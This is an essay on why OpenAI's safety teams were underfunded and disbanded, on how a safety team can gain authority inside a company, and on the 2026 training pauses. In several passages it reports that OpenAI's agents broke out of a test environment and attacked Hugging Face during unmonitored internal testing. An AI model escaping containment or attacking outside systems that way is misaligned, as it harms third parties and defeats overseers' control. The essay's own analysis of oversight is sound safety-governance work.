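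In the announcement, OpenAI sought machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Leike did the same when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, and said that most of the people the team was trying to hire were new to the subject. In his view, there were too few experienced alignment researchers to choose from, and a newcomer might see the problem differently. Recruits didn't need a PhD and could learn what they needed to know about alignment on the job. He said "the bigger filter" was whether applicants really cared about the problems and were very good at coding and machine learning.

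So Leike asked for motivation and skill but was willing to teach understanding. Ruth would have had a good chance of being hired despite her estimate of 1%. Owen, who needs help with routine experiments, would have failed the coding interviews.

The selection process also leaned toward technical skill. Applicants sent a CV and wrote about why they wanted the job. After a technical screening and an introductory chat with a team member, they had two to four interviews on coding or machine learning and one on cultural fit. The cultural-fit interview therefore made up at most a third of the final interviews.

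Leike didn't mention asking anyone for a probability of doom. He probably didn't need to, because the superalignment team's purpose discouraged some doubters from applying. One member called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team, according to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece critical of the company. Doubters could still apply, but Leike suggested that listeners who were sceptical about long-run problems might prefer OpenAI's Safety Systems team, which worked on existing models.

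Leike wanted his team to feel safe voicing "spicy takes" about its approach, and he also invited outsiders to criticise the plan. When he and others later described the team's end, they mostly talked about compute and didn't blame the people it had hired.

### What 20% meant

The team needed compute more than most research groups do, because Leike's strategy was to use more compute to make more progress on alignment. With more chips, the team could have AI models check each other's work more thoroughly, or examine every part of a large model automatically instead of a few parts by hand. Eventually it could run many copies of the automated researcher. Leike told AXRP that OpenAI chose 20% because that was enough to show the company was serious. A much larger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train frontier models.

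The promise covered the chips OpenAI already had and those it had ordered. But Leike told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". If his researchers developed a method and another group was better at running it on a large scale, that group might use much of the allocation. He said the team still had to work out how to use so much compute wisely. It might need much less than 20%, or it might ask for more. In July 2023 he was confident that the team would get more if it had a good plan.

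Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

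These readings of the commitment give the team very different amounts of compute in its first year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, an invented number. If the team was due 20% every year, it should have had 20,000 chips from the start. If it was due 5% a year, it should have had 5,000. If most of the compute was to come at the end, it might have had 1,000 chips in each of the first three years and 17,000 in the last.

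In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the superalignment team said it actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI planned to provide most of the promised compute in 2026 or 2027, though on this most generous reading the company was still keeping its promise when it closed the team. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had planned to provide most of the compute later, she would presumably have told him to wait.

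OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior staff regularly turned down the superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune. The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

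OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's request for comment in 2024. Researchers on the team believed the company reserved its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI has since disputed. The two reports may also share some sources, so the six people in one and the four in the other may total fewer than ten. But Leike has said publicly that his team struggled for compute, and OpenAI doesn't contradict him on that in its quoted replies.

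Leike told the New Yorker that his team's creation had been "a pretty effective retention tool". It must have helped with recruitment too. In 2023 he pitched the team to 80,000 Hours' listeners, saying that it had a lot of resources and that OpenAI was really backing it. Anyone who joined OpenAI that summer because they cared about alignment had good reason to count the compute as part of the offer.

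### The board crisis and the resignations

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, he had told other directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

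Sutskever remained an employee until the following May but never returned to work. Some reports said he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. They also thought he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. Leike had been running the research with Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and now had to ask for compute on his own from executives whose boss Sutskever had tried to remove.

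Sutskever's departure became public on Tuesday 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In a warm farewell message, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman and the other leaders by name (Fortune, 2024). This is hard to reconcile with his reported remark about the button. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been polite, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of people who criticised it.

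Leike also resigned, but was less diplomatic. On 17 May he published his reasons, which Fortune covered the same day in Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Safety culture and processes, he wrote, had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and its research was getting harder to do. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to learn to "feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work deserved.

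OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a plan to focus much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theories about how to make later, more powerful models safe. Their reply gives a real answer about how to do safety research, but it doesn't explain what had happened to the compute.

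### Four explanations for the team's failure

There are four plausible reasons why the team failed, and they would leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Executives did not share the team's view of the risk | Weak support from the first budget onwards, whoever led the team |
| The team's leaders lost standing after the board crisis | Good support until November 2023 and a sharp fall afterwards |
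| Compute was scarce for everyone | Similar refusals for other research groups, and no particular reason to close this one |
| The work was better done across the company | The same research continuing elsewhere with enough resources |

The loss of standing mattered. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problems with compute got worse after the crisis, when Sutskever disappeared from the office, but a sixth said that the shortage had plagued the team "from the get-go". Both accounts can be true if support was poor in the summer and terrible by the winter. All the sources agreed that the team never came close to 20%, so it fell well short even in the four months when Sutskever was still chief scientist and a director in good standing. OpenAI reviewed compute quarterly, so it must have had at least one chance in that time to give the team a large allocation.

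A small first budget would have been defensible, because Leike said in July that his team wasn't ready to use the full amount. But the company could have written a schedule for increasing it as the research matured. Kahn's source said the team never learned which interpretation of the promise applied.

Scarcity is a weak explanation for the broken promise, even though every AI company was short of GPUs and Leike had acknowledged the trade-off with training frontier models. A company only needs to reserve compute for a team when compute is scarce. The promise also applied to a fixed quantity, 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it should have become easier to keep as the company bought more. If OpenAI had doubled its supply within a year, that quantity would have been only 10% of the new total.

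OpenAI hasn't published how often it refused other research groups' flex requests, which would settle much of this. If a group working on image generation was refused just as often, superalignment was merely unlucky. The account of old chips suggests otherwise, although OpenAI disputes the researchers' explanation for it. Scarcity can explain why the team had to compete for compute, but not why it kept losing despite a public guarantee or why OpenAI closed it.

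Spreading the superalignment team's work across the company has more merit than the team's sympathisers usually admit. OpenAI had planned from the beginning for many teams to contribute. Work on aligning current models had already moved out of the old alignment team and grown to more than a hundred people, which looks like a success. Researchers who work near real products also find out sooner whether their methods are useful, and Leike told AXRP that this was part of the reason for being at OpenAI. He hoped his team's techniques would help align GPT-5. OpenAI did not abandon the subject either, and its current advertisement for misalignment researchers describes work close to what the superalignment team did.

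The timing counts against the view that OpenAI decided on the merits to distribute the team's research. A company that had done so would normally prepare a plan and persuade the programme's leaders. OpenAI told the staff after both leaders had resigned, one of them in public protest. Moving 25 people to other groups also does not explain why the team was refused compute earlier. There was also a reason to have a separate team, since a product group has urgent problems with the current model and little incentive to spend months on a problem that may appear in three years.

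The executives' beliefs are the hardest to test because their public statements conflict. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI's 2023 announcement also mentioned extinction. By June 2025, in an essay quoted by the New Yorker, Altman was promising that "We'll all get better stuff". The magazine's writers thought he had reduced the alignment problem to something like the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. The blogger thezvi, a persistent critic of OpenAI, thinks Altman played up the risks when it was useful to him and played them down when it wasn't, but concedes that he stayed candid about the danger for longer than was good for business.

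Other evidence suggests the team's outlook had little support at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about AGI safety. He said his concerns began before the board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". Leike's advice to "feel the AGI" also implies he thought some of his colleagues were not already doing so.

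But executives who think the risk is high can still deny a safety team GPUs, perhaps because they think its research won't work or that a less careful competitor will overtake them if they spend a fifth of their chips on it. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks the automated researcher is unrealistic would refuse the same requests as one who puts it at 0.1%. Leike complained about priorities, not about anyone's forecast, much as Dario Amodei's group had before him.

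The most likely account is therefore that OpenAI's leaders gave the research a lower priority than their announcement implied, and that after November 2023 the team no longer had anyone senior enough to make up for it. The low priority did more harm because resources were scarce. Once the team's leaders had gone, reassignment was a tolerable way to employ its 25 good researchers. This account relies heavily on anonymous sources, and internal budgets could still prove it wrong, but it fits both the early shortage and the later decline.

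A different hiring standard would have made very little difference, because the team would not have controlled the quarterly compute budget whether Leike had hired brilliant sceptics or people who were certain of doom.

### AGI Readiness and Miles Brundage

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was a policy group that advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of CNBC's reporting, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*.

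Brundage wrote in a farewell post that he was leaving to publish more freely and to be more independent than an employee of an AI company can be. He also wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. The remaining members of his team would move to other groups. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, and presented the move as a chance to have a wider influence.

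Brundage left on much friendlier terms than Leike, and compute had little to do with it. He wanted to be an adviser independent of AI companies, which meant leaving eventually however well OpenAI treated him, so his reasons are weak evidence of how it treated his team. OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team when he left, instead of finding a new leader, is stronger evidence. It had done the same with superalignment five months earlier. Companies usually replace the head of an essential department such as finance, but they sometimes close a group that exists mainly because a particular person wanted to run it. Both teams may have been more like such a group than their titles suggested.

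### Mission Alignment and Joshua Achiam

Before AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI had created another small team with a similar-sounding purpose. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead this new Mission Alignment team. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams.

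The mission alignment team's name makes it easy to mistake its work for alignment research. According to Platformer, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a more technical description from the company, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people could promote a mission, but they couldn't do much to keep AI systems safe and aligned at a company of OpenAI's size. Counting them as another superalignment team would exaggerate what OpenAI lost by closing the team.

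OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, called them routine, and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* notes that the company didn't specify where they would work or whom they would report to. Without those details, outsiders can't check the explanation. "Similar work" could mean continuing the same project under another manager or spending an afternoon a week on it.

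Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", responsible for studying how AI may reshape society. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that he saw the new role as serving the same mission. It wasn't clear whether he would have a team, though he planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company.

About five months later, in July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years at OpenAI. He had joined as an intern in 2017. The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered his departure in 吕 (2026), *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*. Achiam said that he had no specific reason for leaving and had thought about it for a long time. He said the world now knew the "secret" of AI's potential, so he could pursue the mission outside a frontier lab as well as inside one. He remained optimistic about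 the future and ended his message with a tribute to AGI safety. When the article appeared, OpenAI hadn't announced whether anyone would replace him.

吕 nevertheless treats Achiam's exit as part of an exodus of safety staff. On this view, the futurist post was nominal, and by taking it Achiam lost the right to review new products before their release. That would be a serious loss of influence if he had held such a right, but a team for promoting a mission wouldn't normally have one. Achiam's own explanation is at least as believable, since people do leave a job after nine years, especially if it has recently become vaguer.

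The best explanations for the superalignment team's dissolution don't fit this case neatly. Altman gave Achiam the team ten months after the board crisis, so Achiam presumably wasn't being punished for the attempt to remove him. A team of seven with this remit also wouldn't have competed seriously for GPUs. Either OpenAI thought the work belonged in other teams, as it says, or it didn't value the work enough to keep a team for it. Either reason would lead to the same quiet reassignment.

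The dissolutions may partly reflect ordinary shifts in corporate priorities. Altman has told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI has closed its Sora video app, a far more prominent project than Mission Alignment. But OpenAI had told the public that superalignment was critical to its mission, a claim nobody made about generating videos. If the company drops safety teams as readily as apps, the people on those teams are right to worry about how much priority their work has.

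### Who leads Preparedness

The Preparedness team's tests put it closer to release decisions than any of the teams OpenAI closed. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team, as Constantin recounts, but Scandinaro was no longer running it by August.

A larger reorganisation came in between. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, a role that had included evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job he expanded to cover both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had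 put its safety organisation under a research leader.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work on biological risk, cybersecurity and other areas. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called this "streamlining" before its planned sale of shares to the public. Calcalist reported that the company also said it was integrating safety more deeply into the development of its models.

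OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. It called Jain, who now oversaw the research leaders for each kind of risk, "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The technology site Engadget apologised for its original story after receiving the denial. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) now gives Scandinaro's removal as head of preparedness as the only change to the team. Constantin also published the denial and admitted that comment should have been sought before the article was published, but pointed out that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of responsibilities. Scandinaro moved to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

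The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. People can keep the same tasks and group name while reporting to three specialists instead of one head of preparedness. Each specialist may understand their own subject better than a general manager would, but incidents that span several subjects are harder to handle. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was both a cybersecurity problem and a failure of containment. In the structure OpenAI describes, Jain would have to coordinate the work on both while running the rest of the company's safety work.

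## Giving a safety team authority

OpenAI's executives controlled the budget, so they could refuse the superalignment team's requests for chips. Economic research on when shared beliefs give people influence inside an organisation suggests that a team gains little from agreeing among itself if the people above it disagree. Filling a safety team with people who share a strong conviction about the risk may therefore do little to make its requests harder for executives to refuse.

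### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A chief executive may have the right to approve every safety test. But if she has no time to read the results and signs whatever the head of testing recommends, the head of testing has the real authority.

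In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each spend effort finding out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. How much she loses by this depends on "congruence", written α: the share of her best possible payoff, B, that she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. Leaving out the cost of effort, her expected payoff is

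E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior isn't. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. Suppose a safety team learns the facts 80% of the time. If executives learn the facts for 30% of decisions, the team effectively makes 56% of them. If executives learn the facts for 90%, the team effectively makes 8%, although it is just as good at its job.

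Overloaded or hurried bosses therefore give up real authority without meaning to. Executives at frontier labs are busy, so their safety teams probably settle many small questions, such as how strict a classifier should be. But executives will find time for a flagship model's release, so a team that relies on their inattention is likely to lose its influence over the highest-stakes decisions.

The model also fits safety work imperfectly. In it, an uninformed boss can always do nothing without losing anything. At a frontier lab, the easy choice is usually to launch on schedule, so an executive who hasn't read the safety team's report can let the launch go ahead even if the team recommends holding it back.

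The boss can also hand over formal authority, so that she can no longer overrule the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show that this gives the subordinate more reason to investigate but reduces the boss's control. A researcher will more readily spend three months on a difficult test if a bad result is certain to delay the launch.

Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but they mention in a footnote that a boss might raise it through recruiting and training. Congruence is agreement with the boss, so raising it does not always mean hiring on mission alignment. A company whose executives thought the risk was negligible would raise it by hiring sceptics.

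### Who has to share the belief

*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values. In its models, people who share beliefs delegate more and monitor one another less, because they expect their colleagues to choose as they would. They also put more effort into carrying out decisions, coordinate faster and spend less time lobbying one another, but they experiment less and gather less information.

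Van den Steen derived these results mathematically from assumptions, not from observing real companies. The central assumption is easy to accept, though. Most managers give more freedom to people whose judgment resembles their own.

Van den Steen developed the theory to study mergers, in which each company may have a uniform culture that differs from the other's. A safety team of firm believers in a company of doubters is in a similar position. Its members can trust one another and divide up work without much supervision. But their agreement gives executives no new reason to delegate to them, and executives may watch them more closely than they would a team with mixed opinions.

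A simple example shows the same problem. Suppose executives must answer a long series of safety questions. Deciding alone, they make the choice they would endorse if they knew all the facts 60% of the time. Their safety team gets the facts right 90% of the time, but weighs risk as the executives do in only a fraction c of cases. The team makes a choice the executives would endorse only when it does both. If errors of fact and differences of judgment are unrelated, this happens in 0.9 × c of cases. Delegating therefore leads to more choices the executives would endorse only if 0.9 × c is greater than 0.6, which means c must exceed two-thirds.

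| How often the team weighs risk as executives do (c) | Endorsed choices, team right on 90% of facts | Endorsed choices, team right on 75% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 60% |
| 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% |

Executives would rather delegate to a mediocre team that nearly always shares their judgment (71%) than to an excellent one that shares it half the time (45%). Hiring better researchers wouldn't solve this, because even a team that never got a fact wrong would score only 50% if it shared their judgment half the time, and executives would still prefer to decide alone. A competent team can therefore lose authority if it is far more worried than its executives.

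If every question has only two answers, an error of fact and a difference in judgment can cancel out, so the threshold shifts slightly and delegation is better once c exceeds 62.5%. The value of c will also vary with the subject. Executives and safety staff probably agree almost completely about blocking requests for nerve agents, and much less about whether an ambiguous test result should delay a product for a month. A company can therefore sensibly delegate decisions about classifiers while keeping control of launches.

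If executives can check the team's evidence, they have a better option than delegation, which is to take the facts from the team and apply their own judgment. This would give them the choice they endorse 90% of the time, whatever the value of c. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" when the other party can verify it and "soft" when the other party can only take it as a suggestion. A worried team has most to gain from hard information, because executives may discount its soft warnings as its usual pessimism. A log of a model breaking out of its test environment is difficult to dismiss as pessimism.

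All of this measures success by what the executives would endorse. If they seriously underestimate the danger, the team may be right when it disagrees with them. The example explains why executives would withhold authority from such a team, but it doesn't show that they should.

### What a united team can do

Members of a safety team who disagree with executives can still benefit from agreeing with each other. If five researchers give five different reasons for delaying a launch, an executive can answer only the weakest. If they share a view, they can make the same case at every meeting, and new members can take over when others tire of making it.

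Conviction also makes people more willing to object when doing so could hurt them. An engineer is more likely to risk her bonus over a skipped test if she thinks it could eventually contribute to a catastrophe than if she thinks it is a minor lapse. She is even more likely to if she knows her colleagues will back her.

The team's last resort is to threaten to leave together. Executives will give way if the loss they expect from the departures is greater than the cost of the concession. Say the departures would cost the company $400 million in lost work and reputation, and the delay the team wants would cost $150 million. Executives should agree to the delay if they think the team is more than 37.5% likely to leave.

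That chance is higher if the members have somewhere else to work, can afford to lose any shares they would forfeit, and are confident that their colleagues will leave too. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The threat was credible, and carrying it out would have nearly emptied the company. By contrast, the superalignment team had about 25 members left when its leaders resigned, and OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT without any of them.

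Strong belief can also weaken a researcher's threat to resign. If she thinks the next few years will decide humanity's future, and that her replacement would care less, she has a powerful reason to stay whatever the executives do. If they know she thinks this, they can refuse her request and expect her to stay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

One would expect Anthropic's staff to hold similar beliefs, because the company interviews every serious candidate about its mission and its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. A resignation in September 2026 prompted unusually frank statements about what its staff believed.

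Jacob Coxon, 27, was not on a safety team but worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

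Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic were failing in different ways. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. In another post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

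He knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He had spent three years in total at the two companies, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) relays conflicting claims about his time at Anthropic, ranging from six weeks to four months. His description of Anthropic would be weak evidence on its own.

Two senior researchers still at Anthropic supported Coxon's view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the probability of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

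Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, replied in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers had methods that could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

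Marks's remark about seniority matters most for the theory of delegation, because it suggests that the people who can delegate share the worry. It is only one employee's impression, but it fits what Dario Amodei told CNN five days after the resignation: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the moment called for "extreme caution", so Coxon may have overstated the difference between the companies, at least among their leaders.

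### Why shared belief did not stop the race

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about what their company should do. This could explain why so many people at Anthropic went on building AI if they were afraid of it. Coxon wrote that the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting. In the delegation example, c measures how often people would make the same choice, and it can be low even when they agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

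More worry about catastrophe might not change a company's decision to stay at the frontier. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their company stays at the frontier, 15% if it stops alone and leaves the lead to a less careful rival, and 5% if every company slows down together. They would prefer a joint slowdown, but would keep going without one.

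If every estimate doubles, continuing carries a 20% risk, stopping alone 30% and slowing together 10%. The order of the options is the same, and stopping alone is now ten percentage points riskier than continuing, instead of five. Leaders who accept this reasoning can therefore become much more frightened without becoming more willing to stop alone.

The argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer. If it makes competitors hurry, the risk of continuing might be 16%, and Anthropic would do better to stop. How worried someone is about AI is very little evidence of which of these figures is right. They could overestimate or underestimate the risk, and Anthropic's shareholders have an obvious reason to prefer the figure that favours continuing.

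Amodei's answer is a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. Other companies can adopt safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes this strategy from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

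Amodei's main example is recruitment. On his account, recruits' beliefs give them influence over companies they never join. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

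Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real but doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still badly inadequate. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

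The strategy explains how someone can sincerely fear AI and still help to build it. Its weak point is that Amodei's evidence for its success is mostly Anthropic's own record. Nobody knows how fast and how carefully Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it, so nobody can tell whether the company has reduced the total risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his September appeal to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. He called on companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace.

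At a staff meeting, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Both chief executives apparently preferred slowing together to stopping alone, as one would expect from the invented numbers.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei and his competitors would still be policing themselves. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Unless someone else has the power to make that judgment, the promise depends on Anthropic's leaders recognising that they were wrong.

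### Authority that survives disagreement

A company can give its safety team some rights that hold even when executives disagree with it. The most direct is the right to delay a release. This works best if a model can't be released until the head of safety signs off, because the people who want to launch then have to make the case for it. If the safety team has to persuade executives to intervene, the launch goes ahead whenever the executives are busy or unconvinced.

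A timid team could use such a right to block harmless products. One solution is to let the head of safety delay a product for perhaps four weeks, after which the board must decide. The company could also let the chief executive overrule the team in writing, with a copy to the board. That is weaker than a veto but would make it hard for anyone to claim later that they hadn't known about the team's objections.

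A safety team's right to delay needs to cover more than releases. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before there was a launch to delay. A team concerned with that kind of failure needs a say over training runs and the tools a model can use inside the company.

A protected computing budget also gives a safety team authority, because a team with its own chips can investigate a problem without asking the people whose product the investigation might delay. OpenAI's unmet promise of computing power to its superalignment team shows how much the wording of such a commitment matters. A useful commitment would specify the number and type of chips and when they will arrive, and let the team decide how to use them.

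The head of safety can also report to the board, so that the chief executive can't filter bad news. This requires regular meetings without the chief executive and some protection for the head of safety against dismissal. It also requires a board that can enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't prevent his return.

Belief among executives still matters when a company grants these rights, because those who see no danger are unlikely to limit their own power voluntarily. Leaders who share the safety team's worries now can grant it rights that will still bind the company if they later change their minds or leave. They have to do this early, because the rights are hardest to get during a dispute, when the team needs them.

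### What NASA learned from Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an example of what happens when safety staff depend on the programme they are supposed to check. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

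The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It found that managers had in effect asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA's safety organisation relied on the shuttle programme for its money. Some of its staff attended the important meetings, but they were largely silent.

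The investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs.

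The power over waivers would have been useful at OpenAI. According to Pachocki, as reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the company already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do. He said it had not used them on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because it underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. If an independent authority had required monitoring for every such test, OpenAI would have needed its permission to run this one unmonitored.

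OpenAI moved away from the kind of separation the Columbia investigators wanted when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also oversees research. This may help safety staff hear about new models sooner, but it means Glaese has to weigh research progress against safety within a single job.

The comparison has limits. NASA had detailed engineering requirements for the shuttle, so it was clear when someone had decided to waive one. Frontier labs have far fewer settled standards for what makes a model safe, and a technical authority would have to write many of them while the technology is changing. It would also have to judge problems that no model has yet shown, using inconclusive evidence.

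Independence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow a safety team's advice. In 2006, NASA's chief safety officer and chief engineer, who both had a formal role in the launch process, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were again worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had the final say and overruled them. They recorded their objections but accepted his decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely.

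### Who decided the training pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, which makes it possible to ask who actually exercised authority.

OpenAI froze some research projects immediately after the Hugging Face attack, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. Altman said in August that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for more than two weeks, and that its largest training run was still on hold. The company was also moving many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources to safety.

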